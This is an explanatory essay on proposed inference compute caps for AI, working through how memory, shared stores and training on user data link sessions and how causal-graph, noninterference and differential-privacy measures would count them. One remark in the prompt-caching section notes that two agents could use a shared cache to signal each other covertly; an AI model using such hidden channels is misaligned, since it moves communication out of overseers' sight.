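# How memory, continual learning and training on user data link AI sessions, and what that means for inference compute caps

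## Inference compute caps and what an AI session is

An inference compute cap is a proposed legal limit on how fast an AI system may compute while people are using it. The compute thresholds that governments have written so far apply to training, the long computation that produces a model. An inference cap would apply to the computation behind each answer. In March 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^20 arithmetic operations a second for any AI system.

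That number is hard to apply because one model can hold millions of conversations at the same time. An ordinary conversation falls far below the limit if each one counts as a separate system, but a large enough service will reach it if all its conversations count as one. Conversations that share only the model look fairly separate. But developers now give models memory, let groups of agents work from common files, and train later models on what users typed, and each of these lets one conversation affect another.

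### How a model serves a session

A large language model is a neural network, which does a large amount of simple arithmetic using billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training program runs the network on an example, scores the output, makes small changes to the weights that would have improved the score, and repeats this with the next example. Inference is running the trained network to get an output, without changing the weights.

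The usual unit for both is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication, with FLOP/s for the speed. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, puts the training of models like GPT-4 at about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. (Chips get through more operations a second when the numbers are less precise, by up to a factor of ten, so a limit in FLOP/s means little until someone fixes the precision. Aguirre suggests 16-bit numbers.)

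A model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. To produce each one, it processes the context, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and the model's replies so far. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one partly at random, adds it to the context and starts again. Each token requires about two FLOP for every active parameter (a weight the model uses for that token), plus an amount that grows with the length of the context.

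Providers usually group requests into batches, so that the chips can fetch the weights from memory once and use them for many users. In the cost model of *Inference economics of language models* (2025), the amount of arithmetic for a batch is the amount for one request multiplied by the number of requests. Two users can therefore share a chip and the weights on it at the same time, while the calculations for each remain separate.

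A session is one conversation or agent run with its own context. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) also counts interactions in separate context windows as separate sessions. It represents what carries over as the system's internal state z, which includes the weights, any stored memories and the conversation so far. The system's reply to an input x is a random draw from a distribution p(· | z, x) that depends on both z and x.

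If a model has frozen weights and no memory, the only part of z that changes during a session is the context, which gets longer. The context is discarded when the session ends, so the next session starts from the state in which the model was released, whoever the user is. For example, a user who mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and opens a new session on Tuesday gets a model with no trace of the allergy. Two users who type the same first message may get different replies, but only because tokens are sampled randomly. Information from one session can reach another only if somebody carries it across, for instance by pasting text.

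### Aguirre's two caps

*Keep the Future Human* is a long essay by Anthony Aguirre, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Aguirre wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which he thinks nobody could control. He wants governments to limit computation because the specialised chips that run AI are expensive and made by only a handful of companies, while software can be copied for free and moved easily across borders. He proposes two hard limits, which could be adjusted later.

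The total cap would limit the computation behind any AI output to 10^27 FLOP, including both training and inference. As of March 2025, no trained system had used that much. The rate cap would limit the computation behind a system's outputs to 10^20 FLOP/s. According to the essay, the caps are meant to keep AI from "being too powerful and operating too quickly". The total cap mainly limits power, since more training computation reliably produces more capable models, and the rate cap limits speed.

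An analogy from elsewhere in the essay shows why speed matters. The chief executive of a large company cannot follow everything that happens there, but can still understand the broad picture and make decisions. If everyone else in the company worked a hundred times faster, the chief executive would still nominally be in charge but would have no hope of keeping up.

FLOP/s is an odd measure of that kind of speed, though, because a system can use the same number of operations per second on one very fast train of thought or on many slow ones in parallel. Aguirre worries about speed but also warns of AI systems that "form aggregates that are much larger and more effective than collections of humans", so it makes sense for a rate cap to cover aggregates. Somebody then has to decide when a group of sessions counts as an aggregate.

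The essay's main text does not settle what counts as one AI system. It describes the rate cap as a limit on the inference that "an AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)" can perform, so the cap's scope depends on what "connected" means. Two agents passing messages to each other are clearly connected, while two strangers' sessions on the same frozen weights are connected much more loosely, if at all. An appendix offers a stricter definition, based on which computations could have changed a given output.

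The rate cap corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, based on Aguirre's estimate that 10^18 FLOP/s, the level at which his scheme would require reporting, equals roughly 1,000 of them. He suggests that chips could enforce a speed limit themselves, for example by connecting only to other chips on an approved list. Such a control would limit a cluster's speed whether the cluster was running one enormous agent or answering unrelated questions from many users.

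Aguirre acknowledges that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that better algorithms get more capability from each operation. He cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same held for the most capable AI systems, which is a big assumption, each operation would yield about a hundred times more capability after five years. Regulators would then have to lower the cap to about 10^18 FLOP/s to keep the limit on capability the same.

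### Has anyone adopted a rate cap?

As of December 2026, apparently no law caps inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the compute thresholds of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order, no longer in force, required reports above 10^26 FLOP. The UK has a looser, non-statutory code. None of them attaches any obligation to inference. The comparison covers only those three, so a rule could exist elsewhere, though one would expect to find it in these regimes.

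Ansari regards the silence as a loophole because a developer can train a smaller model and compensate by having it reason for longer or try many answers. A capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more inference compute, and a threshold based only on training compute would not cover the second model.

Rate caps are rare even among proposals. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tabulated the thresholds in proposed international agreements on AI and found only two strict limits in FLOP/s. Aguirre proposed one, and Miotti and colleagues proposed the other, which is ten times lower, at 10^19. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, instead defines the systems it would ban by their capabilities,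 such as matching human performance across a broad range of tasks.

### One session or 33,000

How much turns on the counting is easiest to see with numbers. Aguirre estimates the computing speed at which the original GPT-4, from 2023, would keep pace with human thought. He takes 560 trillion FLOP for each token and about 7 tokens a second, and arrives at roughly 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. (The product is nearer 4 × 10^15, but the estimate is explicitly rough.) Divide the cap by that:

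10^20 ÷ (3 × 10^15) ≈ 33,000

If each such session is counted separately, it uses 0.003% of its allowance, and a provider could run any number of them. With the same model, chips and conversations, the provider would reach the cap at about 33,000 simultaneous sessions if they were counted together, which is a small number for a popular chatbot.

The figure of 560 trillion is almost certainly wrong, however. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* applies the standard rule of two FLOP per active parameter per token. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* reports that GPT-4 consists of 16 "expert" networks of about 111 billion parameters each and uses two of them at a time. Including the parameters that every token passes through, about 280 billion are active, which gives about 560 billion FLOP per token. The 560 trillion figure is a thousand times larger,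 so somebody probably wrote "tera" instead of "giga".

OpenAI's prices support the same conclusion. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) gives a price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. At 560 trillion FLOP per token, 1,000 tokens would take an H100 more than nine minutes at its theoretical peak, which costs about 30 cents at the $2 an hour that Epoch AI assumes. Inference typically reaches perhaps a tenth of that peak, which would raise the cost to about $3, so OpenAI would have been selling at a huge loss.

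With the corrected figure, one GPT-4 session at the speed of thought takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the cap allows about 25 million of them. This changes which services might exceed the cap if their sessions are pooled. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT handled a billion messages a day at around 10^14 FLOP each, an average of a little over 10^18 FLOP/s. All of ChatGPT, counted as one system, was therefore running at about 1% of Aguirre's cap, or nearer 10% if a regulator counts the chips' capacity rather than their actual use. Usage has grown since, and models that reason at length produce more tokens per question, so the largest services must now be closer to the cap, though published figures do not show how close.

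A single session can also use far more compute than a chat. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI, puzzles that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that pace, o3 would have to run at around 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the entire cap for one session. He doesn't show how he reached this estimate, and if it rests on the same per-token figure, it is also about a thousand times too high. Either way, a cap that counts each session separately still limits single, very large efforts, though it allows any number of small ones.

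### Three levels of learning and four kinds of link

So far we have treated sessions as independent of one another. That assumption is becoming outdated because deployed systems increasingly learn from use, which researchers call continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues divide continual learning into three levels according to what changes.

At the first level, only the context changes, so the system loses what it picked up when the session ends. At the second, the system writes to an external store, such as a file or a database, and reads it back in later turns or sessions, while its weights stay the same. At the third, the system's parameters change after release in response to what it encounters in use. These are usually its weights, but they can also include how an agent is put together. The paper describes the first two levels as already in wide use and changes to weights after deployment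 as a subject of research. The levels can be combined, and a system that looks things up in an index and keeps updating that index falls somewhere between the second and the third.

Pacchiardi and colleagues built this scheme to show that safety tests on the day of release miss whatever a system learns later. Applying it to a compute cap also requires distinguishing whether learning at the second and third levels happens separately for each user or centrally for everyone, which they mention only in passing. An external store, for example, links different users' sessions only if those users share it.

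A link is any path by which one session can affect another. The first level creates no links because its effects end with the session. The other two levels, together with a case the scheme leaves out, create four links.

User memory is a second-level store that saves information from one person's sessions and supplies it only to that person's later sessions. A shared store is also second-level, but sessions of several users or agents read it and some write to it, so one session can affect another while both are running. Live weight updating is the third level done centrally. Every few minutes, hours or days, the developer uses current sessions to adjust the deployed model's weights, and every user's next session starts from the new weights. Periodic retraining uses stored conversations to train a later version of the model, usually months afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude it because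 a new release is a one-off act by the developer, not continuous, autonomous adaptation. An old conversation can still shape the state from which every session with the new model starts.

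## How a causal definition of compute counts linked sessions

Whether these links matter to a cap depends on what the cap counts. If a regulator counts only the arithmetic a model does while the user waits, the links don't change the total. In Appendix A of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes counting every earlier computation that could have changed an answer, so a link adds the computation it connects to that answer.

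He offers the definitions as an example, and in the chapter *How to not build AGI* he asks a standards body, such as NIST in the United States, to write the detailed rules. At first, companies would send regulators good-faith estimates every quarter. Eventually, every model output would carry two cryptographically certified numbers, its total FLOP and its FLOP/s. The total cap limits a stock, which builds up, and the rate cap limits a flow, and links between sessions affect the two quite differently.

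### The four terms

Aguirre's compute causal graph of an output O contains every digital computation that might have changed O if its result had been different. This includes the computation the model does to produce O and any computation that went into the input, the training data and the training.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a contract that a different AI model drafted. The graph contains the chatbot's work on the answer, the chatbot's training, the drafting of the contract, and the training of the model that drafted it. If the drafting model had worked from an AI-written summary, the graph would also include the computation behind that summary. The definition is recursive, so the graph of any ingredient that an AI model produced is part of the output's graph. Because the graph is a set, each computation counts once, no matter how many routes lead from it to the output.

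Training Compute is the total compute in a neural network's graph, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). For a distilled model, which is a small model that learns from a larger model's outputs, it also includes the compute used to train the larger model. Output Compute is the total compute in the graph of a single output, including the Training Compute of every network involved.

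In ordinary chat, nearly all the Output Compute comes from training. If a model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 560 billion FLOP per token, the figure for GPT-4, a 500-token answer adds 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP, or about one part in 70 billion of the training compute.

Inference Compute Rate is the flow. Aguirre defines it for a series of outputs as the rate of change of Output Compute from one output to the next. He then restates this as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two. Within one conversation the definition and the restatement agree. Each reply depends on the earlier ones, because they are in the context, so its graph contains theirs. If T is the Training Compute and every reply costs c, then

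Output Compute of reply n = T + n × c

and each new reply raises the total by exactly what it cost.

The rule and its restatement give different results for unrelated outputs. If two strangers each ask the same frozen model one question, the Output Compute is T + c both times. The change between the two answers is therefore zero, even though the model did c FLOP of work on the second. Aguirre surely wants the restatement here, since a rule that gave a working machine a speed of zero would be useless. The two also give different results for linked sessions, where it is much less obvious which he would choose.

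### A presumption in favour of counting

It will often be unclear whether one computation could have changed another. In those cases, Aguirre assumes that it could, provided that it came earlier and a physical path leads from one to the other. Leaving it out of the count requires "a clear reason to believe that a computation is independent". In practice, this puts the burden of proof on the provider rather than the regulator.

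Two strangers whose requests share a batch on one chip pass this test fairly easily. The chip physically connects the requests, but the calculations for each stay separate, which is a clear reason to treat them as unlinked. With user memory, a person's Monday session counts towards their own Tuesday session but not towards anyone else's. A shared store is harder to assess. The provider could log what each session read, but a session might search the store and find nothing useful. If other sessions had written something different, the search might have found it, so even a search that finds nothing arguably leaves a causal path open.

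Aguirre's test also doesn't weight computations by how much they influence the answer. A computation that could have moved a comma counts in full, just like one that decided the answer.

### Where the counting stops

The recursion would almost never end if applied strictly, because people typed almost every web page on a computer, and a fault in that computer could have changed the page. Aguirre therefore stops the recursion wherever "a human has provided a significant change to the input". With this cut-off, the Training Compute of a single network trained on human-created data is the figure that developers usually report.

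The cut-off does not follow from the causal idea. If a person rewrites an AI draft, a different draft would probably still have led to a different final text, so the computation behind the draft affected the result. Aguirre excludes that computation anyway. This makes some sense if the aim is to stop AI from outrunning people, because a loop that has to pass through a person's judgement can go no faster than the person.

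But he does not explain how big a change has to be to count as significant. A person might fix a typo, rewrite half the text, or add one paragraph to a hundred-page file. In the last case, it is unclear whether the cut-off applies to the whole file or only to the added paragraph. The same problem arises when developers train on users' own messages.

One of his examples extends the cut-off further. If a developer trains several models and discards many "trials" on the basis of human judgment, the discarded trials do not count, even though the person only chooses among the trials and changes none of them. If a program made the same choice, the discarded trials would count, because a better result in a losing trial might have made it the winner.

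An early version of Aguirre's essay, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), already proposed that the total cap include the computation used to produce a network's data and ingredients. It cited a proposal by David Dalrymple for the details. The AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page lists Dalrymple's post as *Compute Thresholds*, a set of rules to guard against accidents during training runs.

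Dalrymple also counts causal history recursively, including base models and any models that may have written some of the training data. He counts all computation back to before September 2021, whereas Aguirre stops counting on reaching a person. A safe harbour excuses developers from further accounting if every input is either random starting numbers or data that provably existed before that date. He presumably picked the date because language models had written very little of the internet by then.

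A date is far easier to check than the significance of an edit, and nobody can reset the count by hiring an editor. But the safe harbour gets less useful every year. A model that stayed inside it would have no information about events after September 2021, and no user's conversation from 2026 could qualify.

Dalrymple's limits apply only to the stock. Above one threshold, inspectors would have to watch the run, and above a higher one the rules would forbid it by default. Both thresholds would creep upwards every day and come down when researchers found ways to get more from the same compute. He has no rate cap. (He does deal with numerical precision, by weighting each operation: a 16-bit multiplication counts as 1.2 standard FLOP and an 8-bit one as 1.0.)

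Later rules for counting training compute use other cut-offs. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) counts compute spent on rejected material: if a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission exempts compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data and to train the larger model in distillation. It also exempts compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. This last exemption is another cut-off based on human involvement, but here the person only has to learn something and need not edit anything.

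*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting nearly everything a developer spends to produce a system, because developers could game narrower rules. Its main example is distillation. The widely quoted $6 million budget of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped teach it. The paper exempts open resources that a developer gets for free, but suggests an exception for anything the developer released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then leave it out of the count.

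The choice of stopping point matters most when sessions are linked by AI output on the open web. If users post their chatbot's answers online and the developer later trains on those pages, Aguirre would count the computation behind the answers unless somebody had significantly changed them, and Dalrymple would count it regardless. The European Commission would exclude it, and Casper and colleagues probably would too.

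### A service with a million sessions

Suppose a provider runs one million sessions around the clock, each at 10^15 FLOP/s, or roughly one H100 chip per session. Together they run at 10^21 FLOP/s. Each session uses about 250 times the compute GPT-4 needs to keep pace with human thought, so these are more like agents doing demanding tasks than casual chats.

When the weights are frozen and nothing links the sessions, each session has a flow of 10^15 FLOP/s, a hundred-thousandth of the rate cap. Its stock is the model's training compute plus the session's own work, which comes to 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP for a full day. The session would have to run for more than 30,000 years to add 10^27 FLOP. Each session is therefore far below both caps, and the provider could run a billion of them if it had enough chips.

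Now add a shared store. Every midnight a program reads all the day's sessions and writes whatever looks useful into the store. Every session reads the store before it answers. No person edits anything along the way. In one day the service performs

10^21 FLOP/s × 86,400 s ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A different result in any session could have changed the store, and a different store could change any later answer. Under the conservative presumption, the entire day's computation therefore enters the graph of every answer given after midnight. The next day's sessions have all read the store, so the following refresh brings in both days:

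Output Compute after n nights ≈ T + n × 8.6 × 10^25

Even without counting training compute, the total passes 10^27 FLOP on the twelfth night. With training included, it passes on the eleventh night if the model took 10^26 FLOP to train, and on the sixth if it took 5 × 10^26. From then on, every answer exceeds the total cap, even the answer to a simple request such as one for a cake recipe.

To reduce the stock, the provider would have to restore an early copy, or empty the store and refill it from sessions that never used it. Overwriting the store each night doesn't reduce the stock, because the sessions that fill the new version have read the old one. Without such a reset, a service that keeps learning from all of its own use will eventually reach the total cap, and running more slowly only delays this. A fully linked service running at exactly 10^20 FLOP/s, which respects the rate cap,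 would reach the total cap in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days.

The amount of compute that counts depends heavily on how the provider chooses which sessions to pool. If the program reads a random 1% of sessions, picked in advance, each night adds only 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the service lasts about three years. If it reads all of them and keeps the best 1%, every session counts, because any of them might have been kept.

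Aguirre words the total cap in two ways. *How to not build AGI* applies it to the compute going into any AI model output, which is Output Compute. In the *Appendixes*, both the example implementation and the table of risk tiers apply 10^27 FLOP to training. For a frozen model with no memory, Output Compute and Training Compute are almost equal, so the wording hardly matters. It matters in this example because the store never changes the weights. Training Compute therefore stays at T, and under the appendix wording the service never reaches the total cap.

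### Ten seconds or a day

The flow behaves more strangely. Follow one agent in this service that produces an output every ten seconds. During the day each output adds 10^16 FLOP to the one before, which is a rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Then midnight comes. The first output after the refresh has the whole day's work of the other 999,999 sessions in its graph, and the output ten seconds earlier did not:

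8.6 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 10 s ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP/s

This is about 86,000 times the rate cap and more than 8,000 times the speed at which the provider's chips actually run, even though the chips were running normally at midnight. Ten seconds later, the measured rate is back at 10^15.

If the agent instead files one report a day, the same 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP spreads over 86,400 seconds and the rate is 10^21 FLOP/s. Here is how the answer depends on the interval:

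| Time between outputs | Measured rate (FLOP/s) | Compared with the rate cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, no refresh in between | 10^15 | 0.001% |
| 10 seconds, across a refresh | 8.6 × 10^24 | 86,000 times |
| 1 hour, across a refresh | 2.4 × 10^22 | 240 times |
| 1 day | 10^21 | 10 times |
| 10 days | 10^21 | 10 times |

Stretching the interval beyond a day makes much less difference, because a longer interval includes more refreshes. The calculated rate can dip at first (36 hours with only one refresh gives about 6.7 × 10^20), but it settles at the actual speed of the whole service. This service therefore always exceeds the rate cap by at least a factor of five when the interval includes a refresh, and is always far below the cap otherwise.

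Nightly pooling produces a higher peak rate than constant pooling. If the sessions shared everything continuously, each ten-second output would pick up only ten seconds of everyone's work, or 10^22 FLOP, and the rate would be a steady 10^21 FLOP per second. That is more than 8,000 times lower than the peak under nightly pooling, although a regulator worried about speed would presumably consider sessions that learn from one another every few seconds more dangerous.

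So far, the rate has meant the change in Output Compute. Aguirre restates it as the compute used to produce the next output, which could refer to just the work that the agent's own session did in those ten seconds. On that reading, the rate for the midnight output is 10^15 FLOP/s, like all the others, and the shared store has no effect on it. The two readings differ at midnight by a factor of nearly nine billion. By comparison, the European Commission expects developers to estimate their training compute to within 30%.

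Averaging over a fixed period, such as a day, would remove the spike. In a footnote to the 2024 revision of *Close the Gates*, Aguirre suggested another approach, a minimum wait between successive computations whenever the computation behind them exceeds some threshold. He gives no formula for the wait, but if a regulator set it at the newly pooled compute divided by the rate cap, the service would have to wait 8.6 × 10^5 seconds, or ten days, between refreshes and could pool only one day's sessions out of every ten. The flow would then at least have a clear meaning for linked sessions, as a limit on how fast a service may learn from its own use.

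### Whose outputs make a series

Following one agent in the calculation above was a choice, because Aguirre's rate requires "a series of outputs" and he does not specify whose. The series could be the replies in one session, everything one customer's agents produce, or everything the model produces for anyone.

Go back to the service with no links. If each of its million sessions produces an output every ten seconds, the model as a whole produces 100,000 a second, or one every hundred-thousandth of a second. Each costs 10^16 FLOP, so the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the interval, is

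10^16 FLOP ÷ 10^-5 s = 10^21 FLOP/s.

The service is now at ten times the rate cap, although its sessions share nothing except weights. Listing their outputs together was enough.

Aguirre's own approximation gives the same answer. For a single network doing inference at a steady rate, he takes the Inference Compute Rate to be roughly the total speed of the cluster that runs it. This is exactly right for a cluster working on a single problem, but for a cluster serving a million strangers it gives a million times the rate of any one session, because it ignores the causal graph.

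It is unlikely that he meant to treat strangers' chats as one system. The 2024 revision gave 10^16 FLOP/s as an example of a rate limit on "a given neural network". He estimated at the time that a GPT-4 session at the speed of thought took about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so a limit on the whole service would have allowed only three users at once. The limit only makes sense if it applies to each running copy. The 2025 figure of 10^20 is ten thousand times higher and is weaker evidence for this reading. Still, in another chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he expects that inference in smaller models will still need huge amounts of hardware under the caps, which would be odd if the rate cap were meant to shrink popular services.

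The more likely reason for the approximation is convenience. Anyone who knows which chips a cluster contains can work out its maximum speed, but to compute a causal graph, somebody has to record which session read what, for every output. Ansari points out that inference requests arrive in huge numbers, often from other programs, and that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Aguirre suggested in a 2024 footnote that a rate cap could begin as a simple limit on how many chips may communicate at high bandwidth. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise attach thresholds to hardware, so any combination of chips that exceeds the threshold needs monitoring, whatever the chips are doing.

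Cluster speed is also useful as an upper bound on the speed of any session on the cluster. If the whole cluster runs below 10^20 FLOP/s, so does every session. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which examines how cloud companies could help to regulate AI, similarly notes that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on any single workload, even if nobody knows what the workloads are.

The ceiling holds only for sessions that stay on one cluster. Suppose the provider splits its million sessions among ten separate clusters of 10^20 FLOP/s each and copies the shared store to all of them every night. Each cluster is within the rate cap, but the sessions are as linked as before and together still run at 10^21 FLOP/s. Limits on fast connections between chips would not prevent this, because copying a store of text overnight takes very little bandwidth.

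## Measuring how much one session can affect another

Aguirre counts a computation in full no matter how little it influenced the answer, so anyone who wants to treat strong links differently from weak ones needs a measure of influence. Researchers in computer security and statistics have developed several, most of them for keeping information secret.

### Alike but not linked

Suppose two strangers ask the same frozen model to name a grey kitten, and both get "Smokey". Anyone who saw the first answer could have guessed the second, so in a statistical sense each session contains information about the other. But the first session had no effect on the second. The answers match because they have a common cause, the model's weights.

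McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* makes the same distinction for computer security, between information sharing and information flow. McLean argues that nondeducibility, an older test based on what one user can work out about another's activity, actually tests for sharing. A regulator who only compared outputs would have the same problem, and would find millions of chats closely related even if nothing had passed between them. To detect influence, someone has to remove or change the first conversation and see whether the second comes out differently.

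Sessions that behave alike can cause harm together even if none affects another. For example, a million trading agents running on the same weights might all sell the same stock in response to the same news without communicating. Measures of influence between sessions will not detect this, and a cap that adds up compute only across linked sessions will not account for it.

### Noninterference

In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer turned the deletion test into a definition of security, which they called noninterference. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it for a machine that receives a sequence of actions α from several users. Let test(α, a) be what a user v sees on performing action a after that sequence. Let purge(α, v) be the same sequence without the actions of everyone who is not supposed to affect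 v. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a by v,

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, v), a)

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot about tax, Ben asks about visas, Ana asks a second question, and Ben follows up. If Ben's follow-up would get the same reply with Ana's two messages deleted, and the same holds for anything else Ana might have typed, then Ana does not interfere with Ben. Rushby's machine is deterministic, but a language model picks tokens partly at random, so "the same reply" here has to mean the same probabilities for every possible reply.

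Nobody can replay every possible sequence, and one replay that shows no difference proves very little. Goguen and Meseguer therefore proved an unwinding theorem, which replaces the replays with conditions on single steps. A user's view is whatever part of the system's state can affect what that user sees. Noninterference holds if the system meets three conditions. Two states that give Ben the same view must give him the same output. They must also still give him the same view after the same action is taken in both. Finally, Ana's actions must not change Ben's view.

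A frozen model without memory passes because Ben's view consists of the weights and his own context, and Ana's messages change neither. User memory passes between Ana and Ben but fails between Ana's own Monday and Tuesday sessions. A shared store fails if Ana's session can write something that Ben's session might read. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, describes the definition as elegant but possibly hard to apply to real systems, such as those with files of sensitive information.

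Some systems allow influence only by an approved route. In Rushby's example of an encryption device, messages may go from the private side to the public network only through the encryption unit or, for address headers, through a bypass. A store in which a person approves each note before other sessions can read it would work similarly, as does Aguirre's human cut-off. Simply deleting all of Ana's actions no longer works as a test, because Ana is allowed to affect Ben by the approved route. The test has to check what happened after each of her actions and delete the action only if its effects never passed through that route. This is harder than it sounds, and by Rushby's account Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was wrong.

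### A shared prompt cache

Prompt caching is a useful test case because it connects strangers' sessions in a very limited way. As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers for each token. If a later prompt starts with the same text, the provider can reuse those numbers. In the usual kind of language model, the numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so reusing them makes the reply start sooner without changing the model's behaviour.

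*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the time difference to find out which providers did this. The researchers sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and measured the time to the first token of the reply. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for new prompts. In September and October 2024, they detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and at 7 of these, different customers shared a cache. After they reported the problem, at least five providers made changes. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that by 2026 most providers kept a separate cache for each account or organisation, and investigates whether a gateway that forwards many customers' requests under one set of credentials undoes that separation.

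A cache shared by all users violates noninterference if response time counts as output, because a fast reply shows that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening, but not if only the text counts. For a compute cap, ignoring response time seems reasonable, although two agents could in principle use the cache to signal to each other, at perhaps one bit per attempt.

Noninterference and Aguirre's causal test also give different results for the cache. If the chip had got the cached numbers wrong, the second user's reply could have been different, so the first user's computation belongs in that reply's compute causal graph. But noninterference holds, because the reply would have been the same whatever the first user had typed. The provider would have computed any numbers missing from the cache.

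### How many bits can get through

Noninterference is all or nothing, so a store that changes one word a year violates it as fully as one that rewrites every answer. Information theory has a graded measure, channel capacity, which is the largest amount of information a channel can carry. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

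Take a 500-token note that one session leaves for another. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the note can carry at most

500 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 500 × 16.6 ≈ 8,300 bits,

or about a kilobyte. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) uses the same sum to compare two ways of giving a model feedback during training. Written feedback of 1,024 tokens, with a vocabulary of 150,000, can carry about 17,600 bits. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3. By this measure, a developer who trains on users' written comments opens a channel thousands of times wider than one who trains on their ratings.

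A full set of new weights could carry even more. GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, if the leaked figures are right. At 16 bits each, that is 2.9 × 10^13 bits, or about 3.5 billion notes. But a network can't use all of that space for storage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random data, which have no patterns to learn, and found that memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range in the literature at 2 to 4 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.8 trillion parameters could hold about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, or roughly 780 million notes. That rate may well not hold for so large a model, since the largest one that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters.

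Both figures are upper bounds, and probably very loose ones. The note reaches 8,300 bits only if every token is equally likely, which would make it gibberish. A real note is mostly predictable English, and the session that reads it may already have the information or may not use it. Nearly everything in the weights comes from web pages, books and code, not from anyone's session.

A session also cannot pass on more information than it contains. A 500-token conversation contains at most 8,300 bits, whether they are passed on in a note or through training. If the developer uses only the user's rating, the session passes on far less. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that in a common type of reinforcement learning, all the relevant information is in the reward, which is at most one bit per sampled answer if the reward is just right or wrong. A million thumbs-up or thumbs-down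 ratings therefore supply at most a million bits, about as much as 120 notes of 500 tokens each, even if the developer changes every weight in response. The users' questions also affect the update, so the ratings are not quite the only source of information. The main advantage of weights is that they can hold traces of a huge number of sessions at once.

The number of bits passed between sessions is also a poor guide to their consequences. A single bit recording whether the tests passed might decide whether an agent releases a program to a million people, while a thousand-word note on a user's taste in films might change nothing. Capacity limits how many different messages one session could send another, but not how much a message could change what the receiving session does.

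### Differential privacy

Differential privacy comes closer to measuring influence itself, because it limits how far one person's data can change the result. In the standard definition, which Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, sets out, M is a randomised procedure, and x and x′ are two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set T of possible results,

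Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] + δ

Here the records would be sessions, M would be the training run, and T might be the set of all models that recommend a certain drug. If ε is 0.01 and δ is zero, changing one session can make such a model at most about 1% more likely. If ε and δ are both zero, changing the session does not change the probabilities, which is noninterference for that session. Vadhan describes δ as an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as publishing the whole dataset, so δ should be tiny.

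The guarantee also holds no matter what anyone does with the result afterwards. If a training run meets it, so does every answer the trained model later gives to someone who had no access to the original data. This makes the guarantee a natural way to limit how much one user's session can affect another's through the weights.

Developers usually get the guarantee by limiting how much each example can contribute to a weight update during training, then adding enough random noise to hide any one contribution. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google trained a language model with 1 billion parameters this way from scratch. The dataset contains 13 trillion tokens. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. An ε of 2 is not especially strict. Because e² is about 7.4, one sequence could in principle raise the chance of some result from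 1% to 7.4%.

In practice, single sequences seem to have had much less effect than that. The Google team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50. But the noise made the model less capable. VaultGemma got 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 40% for Gemma 3, a model of similar size without the guarantee. Across several tests, VaultGemma did about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

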